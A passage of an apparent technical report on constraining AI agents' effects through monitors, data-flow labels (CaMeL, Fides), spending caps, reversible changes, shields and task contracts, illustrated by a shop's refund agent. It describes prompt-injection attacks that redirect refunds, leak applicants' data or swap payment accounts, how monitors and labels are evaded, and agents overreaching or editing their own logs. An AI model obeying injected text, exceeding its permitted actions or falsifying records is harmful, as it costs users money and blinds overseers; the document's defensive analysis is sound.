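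The £100 ceiling meets the conditions, since a run breaks it at the first larger refund. A rule that an apology must eventually follow every refund fails them, because the email could still arrive however long the customer has waited, so no finite stretch of the run is a violation. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to gates that allow or block agents' tool calls, and gives the similar example of a rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. A mechanism that held each payment back until the confirmation appeared could enforce this rule. A gate that must decide before an irreversible payment cannot enforce it, because the gate cannot take back a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment may disrupt an agent that was about to send the confirmation. The shop can get most of what it wants by requiring the apology before the refund, since the gate can then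 detect a violation when the agent requests the refund.

Running totals are within a monitor's reach, because it can take account of everything that has happened so far in the run. In one of Ray's examples, an assistant must not transfer more than a cap *c* to any recipient in one day. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and before it allows a transfer of *v* it checks that

spent + *v* ≤ *c*.

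If the shop capped the agent's daily refunds at £500, the gate would allow a fifth refund of £95, for a total of £475, but block a sixth, which would bring the total to £570. The forty refunds get through only when a rule checks each call separately.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a guard that tracks how much an agent has disclosed in total. They gave an agent running on the model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had consented to. Without a guard, the agent disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the guard that tracked cumulative disclosure, it never disclosed too much, and the guard blocked none of the 120 control runs in which the agent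 behaved properly. A second agent, running on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how often acceptable disclosures add up to an unacceptable total depends on the model.

A monitor can count only the events it observes. Hamlen and colleagues point out that no amount of computing power will help a mechanism that can't observe the critical events. The policy engine can't observe the account closure, because the closure happens inside the billing software.

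Ray's result on what gates can enforce also assumes that every condition in a rule is checked correctly. A gate can compare two amounts without error, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement, and any program that does this will sometimes be wrong.

### Rules that compare one run with another

Rules about information flow fall outside Schneider's class because they concern all of a program's possible runs. Hamlen and colleagues describe a policy for a directory that contains a secret file, under which an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. Nobody can tell from one run whether the program complies, because the policy compares that run with another that never took place.

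Pandey and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents. In their example, a scheduling assistant may tell other people when its user is free, but its choice of slots must not depend on why the user is busy. Suppose it offers slot 10 when the user has an ordinary meeting elsewhere in the day, and slot 11 when that meeting is instead a confidential interview. The user is free in both slots in either case, so each offer is allowed on its own. An observer would have to compare the two runs to see that the reason for the meeting influenced the choice.

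Let *u*(*t*) stand for everything in run *t* that the assistant may take into account, namely the request and the free and busy times. Let *d*(*t*) stand for what it discloses. The rule requires that for any two runs *t* and *t*′,

if *u*(*t*) = *u*(*t*′), then *d*(*t*) = *d*(*t*′).

A single run is always consistent with itself, so no run can break this rule alone. If a monitor looks at one run at a time, it can therefore only raise alarms about runs that are acceptable by themselves. Such a monitor can avoid false alarms only by detecting no violations, however intelligent it is.

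The researchers also gave scheduling cases of this kind to nine language models acting as judges, with 30 trials each. When the models saw one action at a time, eight approved every step. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, objected in three trials, but also in one of the harmless control trials. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time, so their approvals were not due to general leniency. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17.

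The 30 trials came from ten variations on one artificial example, each repeated three times. They illustrate the theorem but cannot show how often real agents leak information this way. In a separate test of 80 episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the scheduling assistant, and its choice of slots never depended on the hidden reason.

A designer who needs such a rule can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message once the assistant has read the private reasons. The designer can also compare runs, either as the agent works or in a later audit, or avoid the problem by giving the assistant only the free and busy times. Hamlen and colleagues propose a similar solution for the secret file, in which a mechanism rewrites the untrusted program so that its directory listings omit the file. This enforces the policy without having to detect a violation.

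### Keeping a limit intact from approval to effect

A monitor can enforce only the rules that reach it, and some limits disappear on the way, as when an approval to send one summary, *S*, to Alice becomes a general credential for sending mail. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that would rule out such a loss:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) is the set of effects that those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, such as "*S* went to Alice", and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. In words, the controls must allow only effects that the policy permits.

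The general mail credential fails this test. It allows a message to Bob, which α maps to "*S* went to Bob", and ⟦P⟧ contains no such effect. The system fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because the condition covers everything the controls allow. In this respect E(M(P)) resembles Miller and Shapiro's authority. The condition runs in one direction only, so the controls may block some permitted effects, although this prevents some useful work. For a rule about totals or the order of events, the two sets contain whole histories instead of single effects.

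A program can check the condition if the policy and tool descriptions use a suitably restricted logical language, α includes every possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. For the shop, the difficult requirement is the one on α. If the description of `issue_refund` omits the account closure, the condition appears to hold, but the customer still loses the account. The condition also takes P as given, so checking it cannot detect that the policy misstates what the user wanted.

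### Identical calls with different justifications

Even a complete account of a call's effects leaves out why the agent made it. The shop's agent might make an identical call to refund £40 because a customer complained or because it read a product review containing an injected instruction to issue refunds.

*Same Action, Different Justification*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a benchmark of paired cases that end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and parameters. The cases in each pair differ in whether a verified chain of steps connects the action to an authenticated user who asked for it. The benchmark has five families of pairs, and the researchers compared how well five defences told the paired cases apart.

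Keyword filters separated none of the pairs, because the actions in each pair are identical by design. A language model that judged the user's input together with the action separated the pairs in the two families where the user's intention was visible, and scored zero on the other three.

Three other models tried as judges stayed near zero when the difference was in the scope of a delegation or in whether anyone could verify the chain, but results varied by model when the user's intention was ambiguous. When the judges could not tell whether the chain was verifiable, they most often erred by allowing an action they should have blocked.

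The paper's own method, Causal-Chain Authorization, separated all five families. It received trusted records of where each request came from, what one party had delegated to another, and how completely the log covered the steps. The judges did not have these records, so the comparison shows the value of the information more than the merit of the algorithm. To get the same result, a company would first have to produce records that an attacker could not forge. The method also does not check whether the content inside a valid chain is true, so the chain from complaint to refund is still valid if a customer lies about a broken kettle.

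### Why companies still write rules about actions

Companies probably rely on rules about tools and arguments, despite these gaps, because such rules have practical advantages. This is an inference from how the systems work, since companies were not asked in any of these studies why they chose their controls.

The billing service's team has already defined `issue_refund` and its arguments, so the policy writer can refer to them exactly. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a refund can cause. To compile one, the shop would have to find the anti-fraud rule, the purchasing program and anything else that responds to refunds, then recheck them all whenever one changed.

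Checks on actions can also be fast. Causal-Chain Authorization had a median delay of 0.1 milliseconds, and *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* reports that its check added at most 0.63 milliseconds to a typical request when requests arrived one at a time. Comparing an amount with a ceiling uses less information than either check, so it should take no longer. At these speeds, a company can check every call without noticeably slowing its agents.

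Decisions about actions are also easier to audit. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that converts each request into a standard form before making a decision, so two requests for the same refund can receive the same decision even if the agent expressed them differently. The paper argues that an auditor can use an ordinary log to confirm that a refund took place, but not to find out why the system permitted it or which version of the policy applied. If the company keeps the standard form of the request, the policy version and any state the rule used, an auditor can rerun a deterministic check and should get the same answer.

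An auditor could confirm within minutes that a £95 refund was under the £100 ceiling. The auditor would find it much harder to judge whether the shop should have expected that refund to make the purchasing program drop the kettle, because that depends on refunds the agent had not yet made.

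## Data-flow rules, spending limits and reversible changes

A company can limit some kinds of effect more directly than it can with rules about tools and arguments. It can control where information goes after an agent reads it, cap the agent's total spending, or keep changes reversible. These controls run outside the agent, so they still apply if a prompt injection changes what the agent is trying to do.

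### CaMeL: planning before reading

A *data-flow rule* limits where information may go after an agent has read it. For example, a rule could allow a customer's address to go only to the customer and the shop's staff. The shop's agent then couldn't send the address to the kettle's manufacturer, whether by email or with any other tool.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a system that enforces such rules, in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs code line by line. Suppose a member of staff asks the shop's agent to tell the manufacturer what is wrong with the kettle in order 1182. A *privileged* model reads this request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the shop's data, and writes a short program:

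```
order = read_order("1182")
fault = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize the fault", order.complaint)
contact = find_supplier(order.product)
send_email(contact, fault)
```

The interpreter then runs the program. Customers can write anything in a complaint, so a second, *quarantined* model reads it. This model has no tools, and the interpreter stores its summary in the variable `fault` without showing it to the privileged model. If the complaint contains an injected instruction to refund ten other orders, the quarantined model may copy the instruction into its summary. But the program contains no refund, and the complaint cannot add one, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the order.

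An attacker could still corrupt the data in a call that the program contains. For example, if the program took the manufacturer's address from the complaint, an injection could supply a different address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The shop's policy for `send_email` could require that the address come from the supplier directory and that the recipient be allowed to read the message.

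Labels combine whenever one value depends on others. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then a text *z* made from *x* and *y* has

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

The policy allows *z* to go to a set of recipients *T* only if *T* ⊆ *R*(*z*). In the example, only the customer and the shop's staff may read the complaint. The summary inherits that restriction, so the policy blocks the email to the manufacturer.

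The shop must then decide whether fault descriptions may leave the company. If they may, it can write an exception, which security researchers call *declassification*. The exception can let some personal data out again, because customers often sign a complaint with their name and address, and the quarantined model may include these in its summary. The label applies to the whole summary and doesn't show which words came from where.

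### Fides: choosing each step in turn

A plan written in advance has to cover everything the agent might find. If an employee asks the agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the privileged model cannot write the program without knowing what the senders are asking for. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time and can use earlier results.

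Fides labels each result as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If a result is untrusted and the planner has so far received only trusted text, Fides stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but Fides then treats all its later decisions as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential calls, such as refunds.

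The planner can sometimes learn what it needs without opening the variable, by asking the quarantined model a yes-or-no question. Fides records in the label that the answer can only be yes or no. A company may choose to let such an answer influence a consequential call, because an attacker cannot fit an instruction into one word. Zhou and Zhang point out that a short answer can still decide too much. If the question is whether someone has approved a confidential draft for release, a false "yes" lets the draft out. In the shop, a false "yes" to "Was the kettle broken?" would cost the shop £40.

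Fides's flexibility requires calling the planner more often, which uses more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, in a test with agents that operate a computer's screen, a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used. A Fides-style design added 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step.

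### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent's developers also used. Costa and colleagues ran Fides with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the injected attacks. With its policy checks switched off, Fides still carried out 21, because the planner could open untrusted variables and continue as usual. With the checks on, it carried out none by Costa and colleagues' count. The benchmark's automatic scorer counted three, which they rejected after reading the transcripts.

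The checks also prevented useful work. Depending on the task category, Fides completed from 41% (travel) to 59% (office work) of tasks, while the undefended agent completed from 70% to 98.8%. Many of the failures were by design. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior an injection exploits.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons make the undefended agent look better than it is, because companies in practice have a person approve its consequential calls, and a fair comparison should count those approvals. The team, which includes the developers of Fides, measured how many AgentDojo tasks each design completed with and without human help. They also tested Prudentia, a version of Fides that gives the planner the labels and policies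 so that it can take them into account. The table shows their results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

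Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because the user can endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. If a trustworthy email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, whereas Fides would require a separate approval for each job. The endorsement covers everything in the email, so the user has to read it carefully.

Kolluri and colleagues did not measure resistance to attack in these runs. They assumed that a person would reject any harmful call the policy had stopped, and so treated resistance as complete. They did test attacks using WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. No attack diverted Prudentia, while between 14.6% and 61.1% diverted the ordinary agent, depending on the model and the website. The users' tasks in WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to open untrusted text.

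The figures for CaMeL vary more. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The competing system that *SecureClaw* introduces completed 59, but the adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

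CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less in more recent models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before it saw the data.

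The same researchers adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The researchers set no data-flow policies, so this improvement came entirely from planning in advance. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although they warn that stronger attacks than the benchmark's might succeed.

### What labels miss

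A label limits where a text may go but doesn't ensure that the text is true. A malicious complaint could cause the quarantined model to report that the kettle exploded when it only leaked. The false summary would have the right label and go to the right recipient. Costa and colleagues call this a text-to-text attack, and Fides is not designed to stop it.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarize job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague. The first two agents treated an injection in the database as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then placed the summary inside its instructions to the third agent, which trusted those instructions and sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as the colleague, even though every agent had followed its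 own rules. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in their tests.

An agent can also reveal information through the actions it chooses, such as which slots a scheduling assistant offers. Fides tracks the direct movement of data but not these *implicit flows*. Costa and colleagues chose this deliberately, because blocking implicit flows would mean forbidding nearly all outside communication once the agent had read anything confidential. CaMeL's interpreter is designed to track some of them, but it can still label a value as trusted when it depended on an untrusted condition.

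Labels can also be too restrictive. *GIF* (2026) observes that any word a language model reads may weakly affect any later one. To be safe, the system has to give the model's output the restrictions of all its inputs. If the agent reads ten orders and uses one to write a reply, the reply inherits the restrictions on all ten. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs influenced the output. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the method removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed genuine flows in 3.9% of episodes.

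CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they cannot express a rule about the whole task. Because the program exists before anything runs, however, another tool can inspect it first. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a diagram of every path it could take, and a *model checker* searches the paths for violations. The shop could require

Always(*refund* ⇒ Eventually(*apology*)).

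No monitor that watches a single run can enforce this rule, but the model checker can find a path through the program with a refund and no apology. The privileged model can then use that path to repair its plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it rejects some safe programs. It also confirms only that the program includes the apology, which the mail server might still fail to deliver.

### Counting what agents spend

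A per-call cap, such as the shop's £100 ceiling, applies to each refund separately, while a cumulative cap, such as the £500 daily limit, applies to the total. The daily limit holds whether the agent has misread a policy, encountered a prompt injection or become stuck in a loop, without anyone having to work out the cause.

A company can set similar quotas on emails sent, records read or computing time used. A quota of reading 20 orders per complaint would have cut short the agent's survey of which towns buy the most kettles, without anyone having to work out what the survey was for. But a quota limits only the quantity it counts, so an agent that stays within its email quota can still send a confidential document in its first email.

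The count has to include everyone who spends from the same budget. Otherwise, Zhou and Zhang's two delegated buyers will each use their own allowance and buy two items between them. Even with a shared count, both agents may go ahead if they check it before either purchase appears.

The remedy is to reserve the item before buying it. Let *L* be the limit, *s* the amount already spent and *r* the amount reserved for purchases in progress. Before a purchase of size *v*, the system checks that

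*s* + *r* + *v* ≤ *L*

and, if so, adds *v* to *r*. It must do both in one indivisible step, known as an *atomic* reservation, so that no other request can come in between. For the two buyers, *L* is 1. When A asks first, 0 + 0 + 1 is within the limit, and the system reserves the item. When B asks, 0 + 1 + 1 is too much, and B has to stop. After A's purchase succeeds, the system moves the 1 from *r* to *s*. If the seller confirms that the purchase failed, the system releases the reservation and B can try.

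If A's order times out, a retry could buy a second item. To prevent this, A's software gives the purchase an identifier before the first attempt and reuses it for every retry. A seller that supports duplicate detection recognizes the identifier and does not fulfil the order twice.

The identifier does not help if A orders from a second seller, which has no record of the first request. The reservation covers this case as long as the system keeps the item in *r* until someone learns what happened to the original order. The second purchase would again bring the total to two, so the system blocks it.

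Withdrawing A's permission after the timeout would prevent a retry but would not cancel an order the seller had already accepted. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the system should keep a record of the unresolved request and ask the seller about it, instead of treating the item as available again.

### Spending mandates

Payments usually pass through several companies, so the user's limits have to accompany them. The *Agent Payments Protocol* specification, which Google published in September 2025, represents the user's authorization as a *mandate*, a digitally signed record that other companies can verify. A user who is present at the purchase signs a cart mandate for particular items at a particular price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate in advance.

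In the first version of the protocol, the intent mandate contains a plain-language description of the purchase and an expiry time. The user can restrict the agent to certain merchants or products and require that the purchase be refundable. The user can also choose whether the agent must ask them to confirm the final basket. If they turn confirmation off, any condition without its own field has to be written in the plain-language description, which software must interpret.

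The signature lets a merchant check who approved the purchase and on what terms, but not what the agent has bought elsewhere since the user signed. If two agents present copies of one mandate to two merchants, both copies have a valid signature. A limit across merchants therefore also needs one party, such as the user's payment provider, to keep a shared count and make the reservations.

### Keeping changes reversible

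Making an agent's changes reversible gives people time to check whether it should have made them. The simplest method is *staging*, in which the agent prepares a change and a person or another system puts it into effect. The shop could hold all refunds until five o'clock, when an employee checks the list. Forty refunds of £95 are easy to spot on one page, even if each looked reasonable when the agent prepared it. However, honest customers would wait longer for their money.

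*Snapshots* let the agent change the real system after saving a copy of it. If the agent corrupts the order database at noon, the shop can restore the copy from eleven o'clock, but it loses the orders customers placed in between. Restoring a snapshot of only the records the agent may change causes less disruption. The shop also has to store the copies where the agent cannot delete them.

With *delayed deletion*, a delete command hides a record at once but erases it only after a fixed period, such as 30 days. This would let the shop recover original files that an agent deleted before verifying the backup. The delay would be a problem if a customer had asked the shop to erase their personal data immediately.

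The shop cannot undo some changes by restoring an earlier copy. Once £40 has reached a customer's bank, the shop can only take a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the first, such as charging the customer £40. Database designers use the same idea for long transactions, dividing them into steps and giving each one a compensating step. Compensation restores the balance but not the original situation. The customer may already have spent the money, and the charge could overdraw the account.

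*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that repair faults in cloud services and undo repairs that fail. The agents follow a rule called *transactional no-regression*, under which a repair attempt must not leave the service worse than before. If the service does get worse, the system undoes the attempt, and the agents can try something else. On two benchmarks, STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, but this figure compares complete systems, so it does not show how much undo contributed. Cloud repairs also suit this approach because an operator can usually return a setting to its earlier value, although undoing a bad repair does not recover requests that failed during it.

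None of these methods can bring back a message after someone has read it. The recipient may remember the information, back it up or forward it, and the sender can't control any of this. The sender can ask the recipient to delete the message, but this depends on the recipient's goodwill, and the sender can rarely verify that they complied. The shop can stage its outgoing email by delaying each message for ten minutes, but it can cancel a message only before the delay ends.

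Compensation is sometimes possible after a secret is disclosed. If the agent reveals a password, the shop can change it, which prevents harm unless somebody has already used the old one. The shop cannot change a customer's home address or medical condition, so that information remains true after disclosure. For such data, the check at the moment of release is the last effective control.

### What an outside control needs

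To limit an effect from outside the agent, a company needs a *checkpoint*, a place the effect has to pass through. CaMeL's interpreter is a checkpoint for every message its program sends, but not for what the recipient does next. The closure of the customer's account bypasses the policy engine but goes through the billing software, where the shop could hold it for review.

A cap also requires a quantity that can be counted. Money is easy to count because £40 is the same amount whether it leaves as a refund or a bank transfer. Disclosures are harder to add up, since one address may matter more than a thousand product codes. When even one disclosure of certain data is unacceptable, a data-flow rule avoids this difficulty by forbidding them all.

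Unless the control can attribute an effect to an agent, a task and an approval, it cannot charge the right budget or undo the right change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish a record of what happened from a record of what influenced or justified it. A log may show that the agent read a complaint and then issued a refund, without showing that the complaint led to the refund. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of logs that would reveal tampering in the 71 works they reviewed. If an agent can edit its own log, it can make its spending look like another agent's.

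Someone or something also has to notice the effect while it can still be reversed, and that period varies. A deleted file may be recoverable for 30 days, while a sent email may not be reversible at all. When the agent refunds too many kettles in January, the shop can correct the record if somebody checks it before the purchasing program counts the refunds at the end of the quarter.

Reputational harm meets these conditions poorly. Suppose the agent refuses 300 complaints in a week, correctly but coldly, and customers share the replies online. The emails pass through a checkpoint, but what customers say about them doesn't. The shop can count bad reviews and cancelled orders, but it will miss people who buy their next kettle elsewhere without telling it. If sales fall, the cause might be the agent, a faulty batch or a cheaper competitor. By the time the shop notices, the emails are weeks old.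 The shop has to guess which actions might lead to such harm, but it can then limit some of them, for example by having staff review public replies or by pausing the agent after 50 refusals in a day.

An agent can damage customers' trust without changing anything else. If customers learn that it read several hundred other customers' orders to study kettle sales, they may stop trusting the shop with their details. Reversing a change quickly may not restore trust either. The shop could reopen the wrongly closed account within an hour and restore every record exactly, but the customer would still know that a refund for a broken kettle had led to the closure.

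## Predicting consequences before an action is allowed

An irreversible effect, such as a sent email, has to be prevented in advance. One way is to predict an action's effects and block the action if they would be unacceptable. The prediction can be guaranteed if there is a correct model of the agent's surroundings. Companies rarely have such a model, so they rely on tool developers' descriptions, a language model's judgement, or a user's answer to a prompt.

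### Shielding

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, so it has to try actions before it knows their results, some of which may be disastrous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed adding a *shield*, a separate program that blocks any action that could lead the agent to break a safety rule. The designer supplies the rule and a model of the environment, which lists the states that could follow each action. The shield permits only actions that would be safe even if the environment always produced the worst result the model allows.

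Suppose a customer of the shop has had four refunds this year. The billing software flags the account on the fifth refund and closes all flagged accounts the next day. Each day, the agent can either issue a refund or send an email. The model has three states:

| State today | State tomorrow after a refund | State tomorrow after an email |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Flagged | Open |
| Flagged | Closed | Closed |
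| Closed | Closed | Closed |

The rule is that the account must never be closed. A check that looked only one day ahead would allow the refund, because a flagged account isn't closed yet. The next day, neither of the agent's actions could prevent the closure.

The shield avoids this trap by working backwards from the closure. Let *T*(*q*, *a*) be the set of states that could follow action *a* in state *q*. The shield starts with the states the rule allows and repeatedly removes any state in which the agent has no safe action:

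*W*₀ = {open, flagged}

*W*ₖ₊₁ = {*q* ∈ *W*ₖ : *T*(*q*, *a*) ⊆ *W*ₖ for some action *a*}

"Open" stays in the set because an email keeps the account open. "Flagged" drops out because both actions lead to closure. This gives *W*₁ = {open}, and another round changes nothing. The shield therefore permits only actions certain to leave the account open, so it allows the email and blocks the refund.

The account starts open, every permitted action keeps it open, and the agent always has at least one permitted action. The account therefore never closes, whatever the agent has learned or is trying to do. The shield enforces an effect limit by blocking actions, but the customer with the broken kettle gets an email but no money. To settle the complaint, the shop would have to give the agent another action, such as sending a replacement.

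The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the shop's developer did not know about the anti-fraud rule, the table would show the account still open after a fifth refund, and the shield would allow it. If the developer was unsure and listed both "open" and "flagged" as possible results, the shield would block the refund even if it was harmless.

A complete model of the shop would have to cover the billing, purchasing and mail systems, some of which other companies run and change. It would also have to cover people, who can react to an email in many ways. The set of tools may change too. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that agents can discover tools while they work, and that no central authority checks whether a tool's description covers all its effects. A cautious developer could list every result that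 nobody can rule out, but a shield using that model would block `send_email` altogether.

### What tool developers declare

The Model Context Protocol lets developers attach hints about a tool's effects. For example, `readOnlyHint` indicates that the tool doesn't modify anything, and `destructiveHint` indicates that it may destroy or overwrite something instead of only adding to it. An agent's software could run read-only tools freely and ask the user before running destructive ones. If the developer leaves the hints out, the default assumption is that the tool may make destructive changes.

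The specification requires the agent's software to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious developer could label a deletion tool as read-only. Hints from honest developers are also limited, because each one covers every call to the tool. A developer could reasonably mark `issue_refund` as non-destructive because it only adds an entry to the ledger, but the fifth call still causes the customer to lose their account. `send_email` also destroys nothing, but it can disclose anything the agent has read.

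The effect contracts that Zhou and Zhang propose would contain more detail than these hints, but somebody would still have to find the effects that occur in other programs. They suggest finding these by combining program analysis, records of past runs and comparisons between versions. In the shop, records from the billing software might show that accounts tend to close after a fifth refund, even if nobody remembered the rule. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts for future research and did not test them.

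### TraceGrant's contracts for tasks

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, describe a system that writes a contract for each task instead of each tool. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request and the list of tools into a contract, and ordinary software checks that the contract is consistent. The contract has four parts:

- *May* lists the permitted operations, their targets and the number of calls.
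- *Must* lists the required steps and their order.
- *Bind* specifies where each consequential argument, such as a recipient or an amount, has to come from.
- *Verify* lists what has to be true after each effect.

Suppose a member of staff asks the shop's agent to fully refund order 1182, which cost £40. The contract might allow one refund, require the agent to read the order first, and require the amount to match the order's price. An injection in the customer's complaint might lead the agent to propose £400, but TraceGrant would block that call because the amount doesn't match. If the agent proposed £40, TraceGrant would authorize one call with exactly those arguments. It would then compare the billing service's response with the authorization, and mark the refund as done only if the two matched.

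Liao and colleagues tested TraceGrant on AgentDojo with an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Attacks succeeded in 9.64% of the 949 cases without a defence and in none with TraceGrant. When there was no attack, the protected agent completed 80.71% of its tasks, compared with 85.28% for the undefended agent. Under attack, the protected agent completed 77.32% and the undefended agent 73.10%. TraceGrant made tasks take 1.32 times as long on average.

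None of 400 attacks succeeded on Agent Security Bench either, while 85% succeeded against the undefended agent. This result is less informative because the benchmark attacks an agent by adding malicious tools. The researchers recorded the legitimate tools before the benchmark added the malicious ones, so no contract could include them.

The researchers also designed attacks on 100 high-risk cases using full knowledge of TraceGrant's defences, and two succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had put their own account number in the bill. TraceGrant accepted the number because the contract named the bill as the source of the recipient, and it could not check whether the number was genuine.

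In the other case, an attacker had added a new account number to a landlord's notice of a new rent. The contract controlled the amount but not the recipient, which was an optional argument of the tool for changing scheduled payments. The researchers had earlier compared the contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks with human-written reference contracts and found none too permissive, so the reference contract for the rent task presumably didn't control the recipient either.

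TraceGrant predicts a call's effects mainly from its arguments. For the fifth refund, the arguments would describe the refund correctly but include nothing about the account. The shop could add "the account is still open" to the *verify* part of the contract if the billing service reported the account's status. But TraceGrant checks that part after the call, so it would detect the problem only after the refund had gone through.

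### Consequence rules that users write

Many people who can't tell what a tool does from its technical name can still say whether they want an agent to spend their money. Yan examined rules based on this kind of judgement. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of consequence, and the system applies the choice to every tool with that consequence.

The system first has to work out which consequences each tool can have. Yan used a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 5, which read each tool's name, description and input format. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the classifier's instructions, it matched human annotators' full set of action labels for 69.0% of the tools and chose the right main action for 90.0%. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous, so accuracy might be higher on a typical collection.

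Yan then simulated "never" rules. Because of the classifier's mistakes, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have let through. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced the 14% only to 11%, because the classifier had assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. Yan concluded that the classifier wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

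To find out how people use such rules, Yan ran a separate study in which researchers had already assigned each action to a category. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and other errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

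One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the cases that an automatic reviewer referred to them. The third group wrote four rules in advance, about spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
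| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Automatic review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

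The rules blocked so little mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision until the agent was ready to act. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 followed a participant's approval and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants, however, had to write their rules without knowing what the agent would try to do.

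It is less clear why this group approved a larger share of the actions it was asked about. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the prompts went to people less opposed to such actions. This can't explain the whole difference, because the group's 133 approvals are 54% of all its overreach actions, including the ones its rules blocked. Participants may have felt their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but Yan did not test this.

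Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the original request, but a traveller who hadn't asked for $12 insurance may still want it when the agent suggests it. All 31 participants in the rules group who were asked whether the agent could phone the airport to confirm a flight approved the call. However, participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had earlier said the agent should never do.

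The participants had no real money or data at stake. Yan recruited 19 members of the rules group later, without random assignment, but excluding them widened the gap slightly, to 25.0 points.

The automatic reviewer in the second group referred all seven overreach actions to every participant, but participants still approved 46.1% of them. A reviewer that flags every case of overreach may therefore prevent only about half of it if people make the final decision.

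### Automatic review in Claude Code

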